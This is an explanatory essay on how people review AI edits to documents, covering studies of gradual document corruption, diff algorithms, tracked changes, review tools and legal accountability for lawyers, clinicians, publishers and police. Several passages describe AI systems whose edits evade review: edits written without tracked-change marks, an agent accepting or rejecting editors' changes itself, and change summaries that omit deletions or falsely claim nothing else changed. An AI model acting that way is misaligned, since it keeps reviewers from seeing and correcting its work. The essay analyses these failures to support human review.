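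All these tests examine the result of one request. People also return to the same document many times, and each edit builds on the last. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) simulated this with a method that needs no answer key.

They paired each edit with its reverse. For example, a model splits a non-profit's accounts into one file for each type of expense, and then merges the files back into a single list in date order. The two halves run in separate sessions, so the model cannot simply return the original it saw earlier. If it has done both jobs properly, the document that comes back has the same content as the one that went in. The score for a round trip is

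sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original, ŝ is the document that comes back, and sim is a measure of similarity that equals 1 if all the content has survived. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate measure for each of 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs nothing, but changing it to 800 g costs a lot.

After ten round trips (20 edits), the three best of the 19 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 80.9, 73.1 and 71.5 out of 100, an average loss of about 25%. Lost points reflect both missing and wrong content. Missing content caused most of the loss in the weaker models, while more of the loss in the leading models came from wrong content, which is harder to spot because the document looks complete.

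The damage was also uneven. Most round trips changed almost nothing, and at least 80% of the total loss came from the few that lost ten points or more. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62% of the runs had no such failure in 20 edits. A user who checked the first five edits closely and found them perfect could reasonably have relaxed, then lost a large part of the document in the sixth.

Seventeen of the 19 models kept at least 98% of Python code after 20 edits, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. One likely reason is that developers can train a model on code by running the code and seeing whether it works, while a contract has no such automatic test. People who trust AI edits because of their experience with programming may therefore expect too much of them in other fields.

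The paper attracted a good deal of attention, and the researchers published a clarification in May. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the experiment as a stress test and explains that the scores do not measure whether a model completed the requested task or whether a user would have been satisfied. The researchers also gave models tools for running code and handling files. These did not reduce the losses, but the set-up was much simpler than a commercial product. Microsoft says production systems can limit the damage with automatic checks and specialised tools, but it gives no figures and has an interest in saying so because it sells such systems.

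The clarification is right that nobody works quite like this. Few people split their accounts into separate files and merge them again ten times, and the reversible edits in the test were harder than changing 45 days to 30. The models tested also date from March 2026 or earlier. The score for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so newer models probably lose less. Opus 5's results in Word also suggest this, but they come from single requests and don't show what would happen to a document after twenty.

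No human checked the edits in the experiment, so it provides limited evidence about ordinary use. The simulation is still relevant to review because it shows what can happen to a document when somebody accepts twenty edits in a row without reading them.

### Where the error shows

A large error that nobody can see may be more dangerous than a small visible one. Reviewers have to look at different things depending on where the error shows, and there are roughly three possibilities.

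Reviewers can find some errors without seeing the old version. In another of WorkBuddy's tasks, the user wanted a flight report to count any delay of 15 minutes or more as late. WorkBuddy changed the rule, but the summary and the timeline still described a flight that was 15 minutes late as on time. To notice this contradiction, a reader would have to remember the first passage when they reached the second. If the outdated statement is in a different file, as with the electricity slides, even a careful reader of the edited file will miss it.

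Readers can catch other errors only by comparing the edit with the source. The shortened payment clause is an example, as is the recipe with 800 g of butter, though a reader who cooks might notice that one unaided. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of change even when models were asked only to correct grammar. The study used three small models and 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. One student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. Claude Haiku's grammar correction removed the "perhaps" and reversed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

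An alert reader might notice the reversed comparison because it no longer supports the student's conclusion. But they couldn't tell from the new text that the student had been unsure. A diff would show both changes. Larger models may be more careful, but this example shows that an edit labeled "grammar edit" can still change the meaning.

The source isn't always the previous version. If the workbook and the slides give the same wrong electricity total, only the approved record shows the mistake. When an AI system drafts a clinical note from a conversation, the source is the conversation.

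The hardest errors to see are in the file's hidden structure, such as typed bullets that only look like a list. Jiang and colleagues describe a PowerPoint table that looked corrected, although the AI system had not properly updated the underlying table.

A picture of a page can hide errors in the document. Park and colleagues tried judging documents by comparing images of their pages with images of the correct version. At the looser of two settings, this method passed 41 of the 91 documents that human judges had failed after opening them in Word. The stricter setting passed only 7 of them, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the good documents. In one task, the page numbers in a header looked right even at the stricter setting, but the header had the wrong style.

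AI systems that look at the page have the same difficulty. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 screenshots of documents before and after a formatting change, with a checklist of 81 possible differences. It found about a third of the changes and often missed differences in font and line spacing. A second AI system that checks the first one's work from screenshots would probably miss many of the errors that a hurried person would.

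The remaining errors of Opus 5, the best system, include many of this kind. Of its 59 wrong documents, 20 had structural faults. In some of these, Word reported that a picture had the requested effect, but the saved file lacked the layer that Word normally adds for that effect. Another 23 had the right object with the wrong setting, such as the wrong footnote number style, which a reader who knew what to look for could see.

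People also tend to find hidden errors late. They wouldn't notice WorkBuddy's missing AVERAGE formula until the data changed, unless they clicked on the cell.

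## How proposed changes are displayed and what the display leaves out

Most people review an edit by reading the marks that software puts on the page rather than the old and new documents in full, so anything the software doesn't mark is likely to go unreviewed. The marks can come from a diff, which a program computes by comparing the two versions after the edit, or from an editor that records each insertion and deletion as it happens.

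### Comparing two versions

A diff program compares two versions of a document by finding their longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come between them. It leaves those words unmarked, strikes out the rest of the old version and marks the rest of the new one as inserted.

A fast way to find it comes from Myers (1986), in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, which became the basis for a new version of the Unix program diff. If the old version has N words, the new one has M, and their longest common subsequence has L, the smallest possible number of marked words is

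D = N + M − 2L

because N − L words have to be deleted and M − L inserted.

Myers treats the comparison as a walk across a grid, with the old words along the top and the new words down the side. A step to the right deletes an old word, and a step down inserts a new one. Where the two words match, a diagonal step keeps the word. The best diff is the path from the top left corner to the bottom right with the fewest deletions and insertions.

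Checking every path would take too long, so the algorithm first finds how far it can get with no insertions or deletions, then with one, then with two. At each stage it keeps only the furthest point reached on each diagonal of the grid, and it stops when a path reaches the far corner.

For the payment clause that lost its invoice condition, the path passes through "The buyer shall pay within" without any edits and stops where the old clause has "45" and the new one has "30". After a single deletion or insertion, the next words still differ. Deleting "45" and inserting "30" lets the path continue without edits through "days of acceptance", where the new clause ends. Deleting the six remaining words of the old clause takes the path to the corner, for a total of eight edits.

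The algorithm that computes a diff runs faster when there are fewer differences. In the 1980s, a version of it compared two sequences of 1.5 million bytes, with more than 500 differences, in under two minutes. Computing a diff for a forty-page contract is therefore quick today, and reading the diff takes longer.

### Counting the marks in the payment clause

The AI system could have changed the clause in several ways. The table compares three of them with the original 15 words, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

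| New clause | Words in common | Deleted | Inserted | Total marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The buyer shall pay within 30 days of acceptance, on receipt of a compliant invoice." | 14 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "The buyer shall pay within 30 days of acceptance." | 8 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| "Payment falls due 30 days after acceptance." | 2 | 13 | 5 | 18 |

The second and third versions both drop the invoice condition. In the second, six of the eight marks are for that condition, so anyone who looks at the marks at all is likely to see it.

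In the third, it accounts for six of 18, and the reader must first decide whether "falls due" imposes the same duty as "shall pay", whether it matters that the clause no longer names the buyer, and whether "after acceptance" means the same as "of acceptance". These three changes may all be harmless, and a reader who has just approved them could easily mistake the last deletion for another harmless rewording.

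The smaller an AI system's edit, the easier it is to review. Developers in Zhu and colleagues' study nearly always found the smaller repair easier to check. An instruction such as "change only the number" helps protect the rest of the document and makes the edit easier to review.

The number of marks measures how much there is to read, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the edit could do. Deleting the word "not" makes only one mark but can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The count can also be low because the AI system failed to make a change that the request required.

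The count also depends on the unit of comparison. A program that compares whole paragraphs would show all three versions as one paragraph deleted and one inserted. The reader would have to find the missing condition without help, and the careful edit would look as drastic as the careless one.

Even at word level, a change can have more than one shortest diff, and the shortest diff is not always the clearest. If "notice to the buyer and the supplier" becomes "notice to the supplier", the program can strike out "the buyer and" or "buyer and the". Both are correct and equally short, but only the first looks like something a person would delete. The software company Apryse sells a comparison tool designed to produce a diff that reads naturally instead of the shortest one, according to its *Compare Word documents in a DOCX file*.

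### Recording changes as they happen

Word's Track Changes feature doesn't need to compare versions, because it writes each change into the file as somebody makes it. A Word document is stored as XML, a format that puts labelled tags around pieces of text. Inserted text goes inside a tag called `w:ins` and deleted text inside one called `w:del`. Slightly simplified, the shortened payment clause looks like this:

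```
The buyer shall pay within
<w:del w:id="1" w:author="AI assistant" w:date="2026-12-01T10:15:00Z">45</w:del>
<w:ins w:id="2" w:author="AI assistant" w:date="2026-12-01T10:15:00Z">30</w:ins>
days of acceptance
<w:del w:id="3" w:author="AI assistant" w:date="2026-12-01T10:15:00Z">, on receipt of a compliant invoice</w:del>
```

The file standard, reproduced in docx4java's *Revisions*, requires every revision to have a type and an identifier, but the author and date are optional. Word also requires an author name, according to Microsoft's *ins (Inserted Run Content)*, a note on how the program applies the standard.

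Tracked changes can preserve intermediate edits that a later comparison of two versions would miss. Suppose a colleague changes 45 days to 60 and an AI system then changes 60 to 30. Comparing the first version with the last shows only that 45 became 30, while tracked changes can show both edits, with a name and a time for each.

But an AI system that writes directly to the file can alter a sentence without adding tracked-change tags, so the sentence looks unchanged. Comparing the file with the original would reveal the edit. Anthropic's instructions to Claude for editing Word files combine tracked changes with this kind of comparison. A later copy of the instructions, hosted by the AI tool directory Smithery, includes a program that uses the original and edited files to check that every edit is tracked under the chosen author name. Products could usefully run a similar check before showing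 tracked changes to a reviewer.

The same edit can also be recorded with more words marked than necessary. An AI system could mark all 15 words of the old payment clause as deleted and all nine words of the shortened one as inserted. The resulting clause would be the same, but 24 words would be marked instead of eight. An earlier copy of the instructions, Anthropic's *docx*, tells Claude to mark only the words that change, because repeating unchanged words makes an edit harder to review.

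Tracked changes also depend on every program that later opens the file. WordPad, the simple editor that Microsoft used to include with Windows, could open a document containing tracked deletions, but according to Microsoft's *del (Deleted Run Content)*, it left out both the deletion tags and the text inside them when the user saved the file. A pending deletion of the invoice condition would have become permanent without anyone accepting it.

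### What a text diff can miss

Documents contain much more than words, and a text diff can miss changes to the rest.

Comparing the values displayed in a spreadsheet will not show that a constant has replaced a formula. The WorkBuddy workbook that lost its AVERAGE formula passed Wu and Wu's checks on the numbers and the chart, but failed their checks on whether the formulas remained editable and whether the result still updated when the source data changed.

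If an edit changes a heading from a heading style to ordinary text in large bold type, a text diff shows nothing because the words are the same, but the heading may disappear from the table of contents. Word can track changes to the properties of text, paragraphs, tables, numbering and sections, but the reviewer sees these changes only if the software records them and the display includes them.

Revealing a hidden worksheet changes no cells, because visibility is a property of the sheet. Wu and Wu compared the structure of the workbooks before and after editing, including sheet order, merged cells, hidden rows and columns, and the number of charts and images, and found the sheet that Codex had exposed.

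Word stores comments separately from the main text, and they aren't on the standard's list of trackable revisions. If Copilot deletes a comment while changing the paragraph it's attached to, a diff of the text won't show the deletion.

*Moved passages.* An ordinary diff matches words that appear in the same order in both versions, so it shows a moved passage as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. Suppose the AI system moves the invoice condition to the front of the clause: "On receipt of a compliant invoice, the buyer shall pay within 45 days of acceptance." The diff shows 12 marks although no word is missing, while the edit that removes the condition entirely produces only eight. If a whole paragraph moves from page 3 to page 30, the reader has to compare the two copies by eye to find out whether anything in it changed.

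Software can show moves if it is designed to detect them. Word's file format has separate tags for where moved text came from and where it went. *Metag* (2026) describes a viewer, from a research project on scientific peer review, that puts two versions of a paper side by side, with deletions in red, additions in green and moved text in blue.

Rewording causes similar trouble. Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026) explain in *Making Revisions Understandable*, a survey of research on text revision, that diffs based on matching strings often miss paraphrases and moves. Newer methods match passages by meaning, which could help a reader by placing "falls due" next to "shall pay". However, the software has to judge which phrases correspond, and a wrong match could make a real change look like a paraphrase.

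A diff doesn't mark text that should have changed but didn't. If an edit changes a 45-day payment period, for example, a clause that still charges interest from the 46th day appears unmarked. A reviewer is more likely to find that clause by searching the document for "45" and "46" than by going from mark to mark.

A product could address most of the other gaps by comparing the files' structure as well as their text and listing the differences beside the diff, such as "one comment removed" or "one worksheet now visible". Park and colleagues' checking program does something similar for Word. When an edit fails, it reports the incorrect property with its actual and correct values, for example a footnote numbered with Arabic numerals instead of lowercase letters. The program compares the edited file with a correct document, which a reviewer usually lacks, but the original file is enough to show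 that a comment has disappeared.

### How much to decide at once

The reviewer accepts or rejects the displayed changes in units that can be as small as a word or as large as the whole document.

Small units give the most control, but they can depend on one another. In the reworded payment clause, the 18 marked words form five separate revisions (three deletions and two insertions). Accepting or rejecting each one separately allows 32 combinations, 24 of which leave a broken sentence, such as one containing "30 days of after acceptance". The right combination accepts the first four revisions and rejects the last, giving "Payment falls due 30 days after acceptance, on receipt of a compliant invoice." To find it, the reviewer has to recognise which revisions belong together.

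Grouping changes avoids broken sentences. *PaperDebugger* (2025) describes an add-on of the same name for the academic writing site Overleaf, which presents each suggestion as a patch with a before-and-after diff. The author can apply the patch with one click. But a patch, like a preview of a whole clause, can combine a good change with a bad one.

Large changes are the hardest to display. Google's Smart Paste, which adjusts code after a programmer pastes it, shows suggested changes within the existing code. Developers struggled to interpret large changes shown this way, but an internal study described in *Smart Paste* (2025) found that they still preferred it. The tool uses a single alert colour because the usual green and red could suggest that an insertion is fine and a deletion is an error. In an early design, suggestions vanished when the developer moved the cursor or scrolled them out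 of view, even if the developer was checking a suggestion against other code in the file.

Another common solution is to collapse large changes. The code review tool in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) shows small edits in full and abbreviates larger ones until the user opens them. This keeps the page tidy, but it initially hides parts of the edits that need the most reading.

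The largest unit a reviewer can accept is the whole set of changes, as with an Accept All button. Software can also make the decisions itself. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) gives an example in which an AI agent working on a news article with tracked changes from two editors accepted eight changes and rejected six. The agent listed the changes by their identifiers and received only the number of changes as confirmation. So when a tracked change disappears, that doesn't show that a person decided on it.

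*TreeWriter* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an editor that divides a document into a tree of sections and subsections. The AI assistant proposes changes to one section at a time. A dialog shows the original on the left and the highlighted changes on the right, and the user can revise the proposal before accepting it.

Twelve students made six edits to a 4,000-word article in TreeWriter and six to another article in Google Docs with Gemini. They rated their control over edits at 5.0 out of 7 in TreeWriter and 3.75 in Google Docs. One said the highlighted changes helped them compare versions and reduced the effort of editing. Another, while using Google Docs, asked whether they could use an external diff tool. Several complained that Gemini's text had landed in the wrong place or turned whole paragraphs into headings. TreeWriter's sections limited where an AI edit could go, and one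 participant valued controlling the scope of a change.

These results are weak evidence that highlighting or narrow edits help. The group was small, TreeWriter's developers ran the study, and the two editors used different AI models. The only difference the researchers single out as statistically significant after correction concerned exploring ideas in a separate writing task.

The ratings also measure how much control people felt they had. Many participants said they often accepted suggestions without inspecting them closely, even though TreeWriter asked them to confirm each one. They also tended to let the assistant find the passage to edit instead of navigating the document themselves. Confining an edit to one section limits the damage it can do, but a reviewer who sees only the payment section won't notice an interest clause in another section.

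### Summaries of changes

A reviewer with hundreds of marked changes to read may prefer a summary. AI systems can write one easily, but the reviewer then has to trust the summary as well as the edit.

Lan and colleagues report that automatic summaries of document edits still omit changes and include claims that the edits don't support, particularly in long documents. For example, a summary could omit the loss of the invoice condition or include the unsupported claim that "no other terms changed".

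Displaying a reason for each change can make a mistake look deliberate. Research in this field sorts edits by intention, such as correcting grammar, adding information or simplifying the text. Lan and colleagues' formal definition assumes that each edit action has an intention. This is reasonable for human writers, but an AI system can drop a condition from a payment clause by accident. If the software still has to give a reason, it might display "simplified the payment clause".

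A second AI system could write the summary, so that reviewers don't have to rely on the system that made the edit to report its own mistakes, but it might miss the same things. An ordinary program can produce a more dependable list directly from the diff that quotes every deletion. However, it cannot identify which deletions matter, and in a long contract the list may be nearly as tiring to read as the marked changes.

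The AI system could summarize the changes, putting those it rates as important first and linking each statement to the marked text, while an ordinary program lists every change the summary omits. For the shortened payment clause, the summary would report the change from 45 to 30 days. Beneath it, under "Changes not mentioned above", the reviewer would find "Deleted: on receipt of a compliant invoice".

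## Who answers for the text once it is saved

If everyone overlooks the struck-out words and the buyer signs the contract without its invoice condition, the buyer has to honour the shortened clause, because a signature generally binds a party even if no one read the document. The buyer can demand an explanation from the lawyer who accepted the edit and sue the lawyer's firm. The buyer could also ask the AI system what happened and would probably get a plausible answer, but no court can fine the system or make it testify.

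### Why a person has to adopt the text

The case for a human approver is largely that people who rely on a document need somebody who can explain it under questioning and who has something to lose if it is wrong. Software has nothing to lose, so a person has to adopt the text, treating every word as their own statement, whatever wrote it. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* quotes Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, who told a conference in October, "The software does not testify. Your officer is the one who testifies." People may also check a text more carefully if they expect to answer for it, an idea researchers have tested in experiments on automation bias.

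An approver has really adopted an edit only if they knew what changed, could have refused it and had time to judge it.

The lawyer who saw "on receipt of a compliant invoice" struck through knew about the change, but a colleague who received a clean copy had no way of seeing the deletion and so cannot adopt it. It also matters whether the approver understands the purpose of the deleted words. A sales assistant may see the deletion without knowing that the condition protects the buyer.

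To refuse a change, a reviewer needs authority and time as well as a Reject button. If a manager has already told the supplier that the contract is ready, a trainee can still click Reject, but will face consequences for it. A lawyer can judge sixty changes in an hour, but can do little more than approve them in five minutes.

If one of these conditions is missing, a court can still punish the person who signed, but not on the grounds that they adopted the text. The argument also shows only that somebody with something to lose must answer for the text. That could be a company instead of the reviewer, since a company can pay a fine and its managers can answer questions.

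### Lawyers

Court filings have the clearest rules, and there are now many cases. In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every brief filed for a client. A lawyer who presents a brief to the court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. The rule does not mention AI. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, questions how well the rule deters lawyers from filing invented citations and argues for amending it.

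A patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.*, addressed who has to make the inquiry. Lexos's lawyers had filed two briefs containing invented citations and quotations and misstatements of the law, all generated by AI. In February, Judge Julie Robinson held that all five lawyers who signed had violated Rule 11, Thyagarajan reports for the legal news site Bar and Bench.

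The five had done very different amounts of work. According to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*, two had not read the briefs at all. The local lawyer in Kansas had read them but had not checked the citations, although he had found a wrong one in an earlier brief. Another had helped with the drafting but had been told to make limited edits, not to do a "substantive review", so he comes closest to lacking the power to judge the text. But he could have declined to sign, and Robinson found that a reasonable inquiry would have shown him numerous errors.

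A signature under Rule 11 therefore creates a duty to check, but it doesn't show that the signer checked. Judges who want evidence ask what steps the signer took. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) explains why the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. The court had ordered the lawyer to explain whether and how she had verified the brief. She said the errors came from inaccurate summaries on public legal websites, but the judges looked up the summaries and found none of the quotations there. She described no steps to verify the brief's factual claims, and the court concluded that she had taken none.

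The same court had earlier considered making lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the idea after many commenters argued that existing rules already required accurate filings. The certificate would have been weak evidence, because a lawyer who signs briefs without reading them could do the same with the certificate.

Having AI check the work does not satisfy Rule 11. In a New York trademark case described in National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. Judge Failla held that, even if she believed his whole explanation, he had violated the rule by citing cases he had not read. Because he had kept filing false citations, she entered a default judgment, so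 his client, who probably had the least control over the briefs, lost without a trial. In October she also ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a Louisiana case involving an AI edit. A law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, and fined him $1,000. The clerk's check covered only the draft from before Claude's edit.

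The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which advises lawyers on ethics but does not bind courts, is more flexible. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* notes that the ABA expects lawyers to verify AI output independently, but under the opinion, how much they should check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many contracts may not need to read them all if they have tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate.

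Checking a sample is reasonable for a first look at a thousand contracts. It is riskier for edits, because most of the damage that Laban and colleagues measured came from a few large failures, and a small sample could easily contain none. Sampling is also not enough for legal citations, at least in California, where an appeals court held in July that lawyers must personally verify every legal authority they cite and cannot delegate the job, according to Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026).

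One reason so many of these cases come to light is that an opponent or a judge can look up a citation in minutes. By June, a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin listed 1,600 court documents containing material invented by AI, 1,116 of them American. Nobody can look up an invoice condition that is missing from a contract. Rule 11 does not cover contracts, and although the lawyer's duty of care to the client does, it usually comes into play only after the error has cost the client money.

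### Clinicians and journal authors

For a clinical note, the signature is again the main evidence of review. In US hospitals that take part in Medicare, the person responsible for the care must authenticate each entry in the patient's record (42 C.F.R. § 482.24). Medicare's guidance for hospital inspectors rules out authenticating an entry that the clinician cannot review, and does not treat a failure to object within a set time as approval. Under this guidance, an AI edit that stands unless somebody undoes it would not count as authenticated, but a note that a clinician opens and signs two seconds later probably would.

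*Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) describes a cardiology department in Amsterdam where an AI system listens to consultations and drafts the notes. Meijer and de Jong regard clinicians as fully responsible for whatever they sign. Specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, but Meijer and de Jong found this unsafe with AI drafts, which contain kinds of mistakes that readers do not expect. The system turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for plant care. When a patient described their history of cancer, the system wrote a note that advised continuing chemotherapy.

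The department's first evaluation found that documentation time per visit was about 30% lower, although doctors needed somewhat longer between patients to wait for the draft and check it. If a clinic uses that extra time for another appointment, its doctors are still responsible for the note but don't have time to judge it. The recording is deleted a week after the system produces the note, and after that nobody can compare the signed text with what the patient said.

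Medical journals rely on authors' declarations. Many follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), under which an author must contribute substantially to the work, draft or critically revise the text, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for the work. AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. Authors must disclose how they used AI and should carefully review and edit its output. But a journal editor usually sees only the declaration and the manuscript, which don't show whether the authors revised an AI draft carefully or left it alone.

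The ICMJE also expects each author to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts. Authors can therefore divide up the checking, as long as they can say who checked what. In the Lexos case, all five signers answered for the briefs.

### Public-interest text in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives publishers a reason to review text that AI writes or edits. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose the use of AI. They are exempt if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*.

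The payment clause is outside its scope because private correspondence, internal documents and advice to a client do not count as published. A report to investors that a listed company posts on its website does count as published.

In July the European Commission (2026) adopted guidelines that define review more fully than any of the professional rules. Someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Editorial control requires the authority to approve, change or reject the text on its substance. Spelling and grammar checks, automated reviews, and quick approvals by an editor who has not engaged with the content are not enough, which implies that the reviewer also needs time.

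They also tie approval to a particular version. If somebody makes a substantive change with AI after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. This rule would cover the Louisiana lawyer's mistake if it had happened at a newspaper. It may be hard to know in advance which changes are substantive, since in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, a grammar correction by Claude Haiku reversed one of a student's claims.

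It is less clear how a publisher would prove that a review took place. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduces a voluntary code to help companies comply. Signatories commit to having policies for human review and to having someone with editorial responsibility, and media companies can rely on their existing procedures, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). But under the guidelines, having an editorial policy is not enough. Only records about a particular article can show whether an editor examined it.

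Publishers should also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them, so readers at least know where to complain. This matters because readers of unlabelled AI text have no warning and depend on the editor to do more than skim it.

### Police reports and Draft One

A police report is evidence that prosecutors use to decide on charges and judges use to decide whether to hold someone in jail, and the officer may have to defend it in court months later. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time*, describe an Australian test of Draft One, a report-writing tool from the body-camera company Axon. The tool's draft mentioned earlier threats against a woman's life, but according to the reviewing officer, she said on the recording that there had been none.

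In the process described in Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera. The officer selects the type of incident and can add details by typing or speaking. A language model then drafts the narrative, with bracketed placeholders where information is missing. The officer can discard the draft or insert it into the report and edit it beside the transcript. Because the draft is based on what people said aloud, the officer has to add anything they saw that nobody mentioned.

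Before submitting the report, the officer types their name under a statement. In the default wording, they declare that they have reviewed the report in detail and made any necessary edits, that they believe it matches their recollection, and that they will testify to its accuracy if needed. Officers who use another company's records system can copy up to half the draft into it, 250 characters at a time, before the statement appears.

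Departments can also have Draft One plant obvious errors, which the officer has to remove before submitting the report. One of Axon's examples is a spy network of highly trained squirrels. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* describes another, about a suspect whose alibi involved a time loop, from a demonstration by police in Warren, Michigan. Removing the sentence shows that someone saw it, but an officer skimming for nonsense can still miss an invented threat, which sounds like something from a real police report.

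Another optional setting requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words, or warns them if they have changed too few. Deleting or moving words counts, so an officer could meet the requirement by reordering paragraphs without correcting anything. An officer whose draft is already accurate still has to change it. Warren requires 10%, and its police commissioner agreed with a reporter that AI did most of the writing.

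Some of Axon's defaults are cautious. Draft One is initially disabled for felonies and for incidents that end in an arrest, though departments can enable it for both. Another default makes review harder, because officers in a new user role can read transcripts and generate drafts but cannot play the recordings until an administrator allows it. If a draft invented a threat, these officers would have only the transcript and their own memory to check it against.

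Until late 2025, Axon's Draft One kept no copy of what the model had written. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation quoting an Axon product manager, who said this was "by design" because Axon did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. EFF argued that without the draft, nobody could tell whether officers were correcting the model's errors or approving its text without checking it, and that an officer accused of lying could blame the AI.

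The argument for discarding drafts, as reproduced in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, is that police departments have long kept only the final approved report and not the edits. An Axon director similarly pointed out that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft. EFF has the better answer, which is that an officer's successive drafts all come from the same person, whereas an AI draft comes from Axon's software, so comparing it with the signed report shows what the officer contributed.

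California now requires police departments to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the report itself, along with a log of who used the AI and which recordings went into the report. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. A report written wholly or partly with AI must name the program and disclose its use. The officer must sign the report, verifying that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true. EFF says the saved draft is meant to let judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which parts the officer wrote.

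An earlier version of the bill would have required departments to keep every draft. A police union group objected that this would burden short-staffed departments and create broad liability, and it called the signed version an improvement (KVPR, 2025). The compromise preserves less evidence, because if an officer discards the first draft and generates another, the law may not cover the one they edited.

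Axon has since added an option to keep original drafts, but it is off by default, so a California department has to turn it on. Draft One still does not save the officer's intermediate edits. Another setting deletes the draft when the department deletes the recording, which would be too early in California if the department keeps the report longer.

According to Police1, Utah requires AI-drafted police reports to include a disclosure and a certificate that the author checked them for accuracy, and Connecticut's prosecutors have imposed a moratorium on such reports. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, have refused AI-assisted narratives since September 2024. According to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*, one such narrative had placed an officer at a scene where the officer had not been.

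At least one court official now wants more than a signed statement. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* covers two recent orders by Daniel Fenzel, an Arizona court commissioner who decides whether there is probable cause to hold a suspect. A Draft One report from the town of Gilbert included the officer's declaration of having reviewed it in detail. Fenzel found probable cause for the misdemeanours but gave the evidence limited weight, because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed. (He rejected a felony charge because the report did not show an imminent threat of injury.)

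Fenzel released the suspect in a drunk-driving case involving another tool, Truleo. According to the disclosure, the facts were based on the officer's account, but the paperwork did not include that account, so Fenzel could not tell whose observations he was reading. Gilbert's police say they know of no other commissioner in the county who has raised these concerns.

Either the first AI draft or the officer's original account would have given Fenzel much of what he wanted. The county's prosecutors instead suggested a longer disclosure, in which officers state that they used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid". That statement would usually be false on a Draft One report, because the tool drafts the narrative.

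### What the records can prove

In an ordinary office document, the author label on a tracked change is weak evidence of who made the change. The software writes the name into the file, so an AI system's edit can appear under the user's name. Users can also change their name in Word's settings. When someone accepts the change, the label disappears along with the markup, and the file does not record who accepted it.

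Version history is more reliable because the cloud service keeps it. But if an AI system works through the user's account, the AI's edits may appear in the history under the user's name.

An audit log is a dated list of actions that ordinary users cannot alter. Draft One's log records each request for a draft, including the incident type and charge level. It also records each signature, with the full text of the statement. A supervisor can see whether an officer was denied a draft and then changed the incident type to get one. In 2025 EFF found that departments had no easy way to list their AI-assisted reports. Axon's guide now describes a usage report that covers every officer.

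None of these records shows that anybody read the text. An acceptance click shows only that someone approved it, and how much it reveals about reading depends on the ratio

P(accept | read) / P(accept | did not read)

Reviewers almost always accept a correct edit whether or not they read it, so the click is no evidence of whether they did. Accepting a wrong edit is evidence that the reviewer did not read it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lawyers who read the shortened payment clause accept it half the time, and those who do not read it always accept it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, so an investigator who started with even odds that the lawyer had read the clause should now put the chance at one in three.

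Corrections are much better evidence of review. If the AI draft mentions threats and the signed report doesn't, somebody probably noticed the mention and compared it with the recording or their own memory. If the two versions are the same, either the draft was right or the reviewer missed an error, and only the recording can show which. So an investigator needs the source and the AI draft as well as the approved text.

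The approval also has to be for that exact text. Digital signatures ensure this with a hash, a short code computed from the contents of a file. Changing a single word produces a different hash, so anyone who checks the signature can see that the file has changed since the person signed it.

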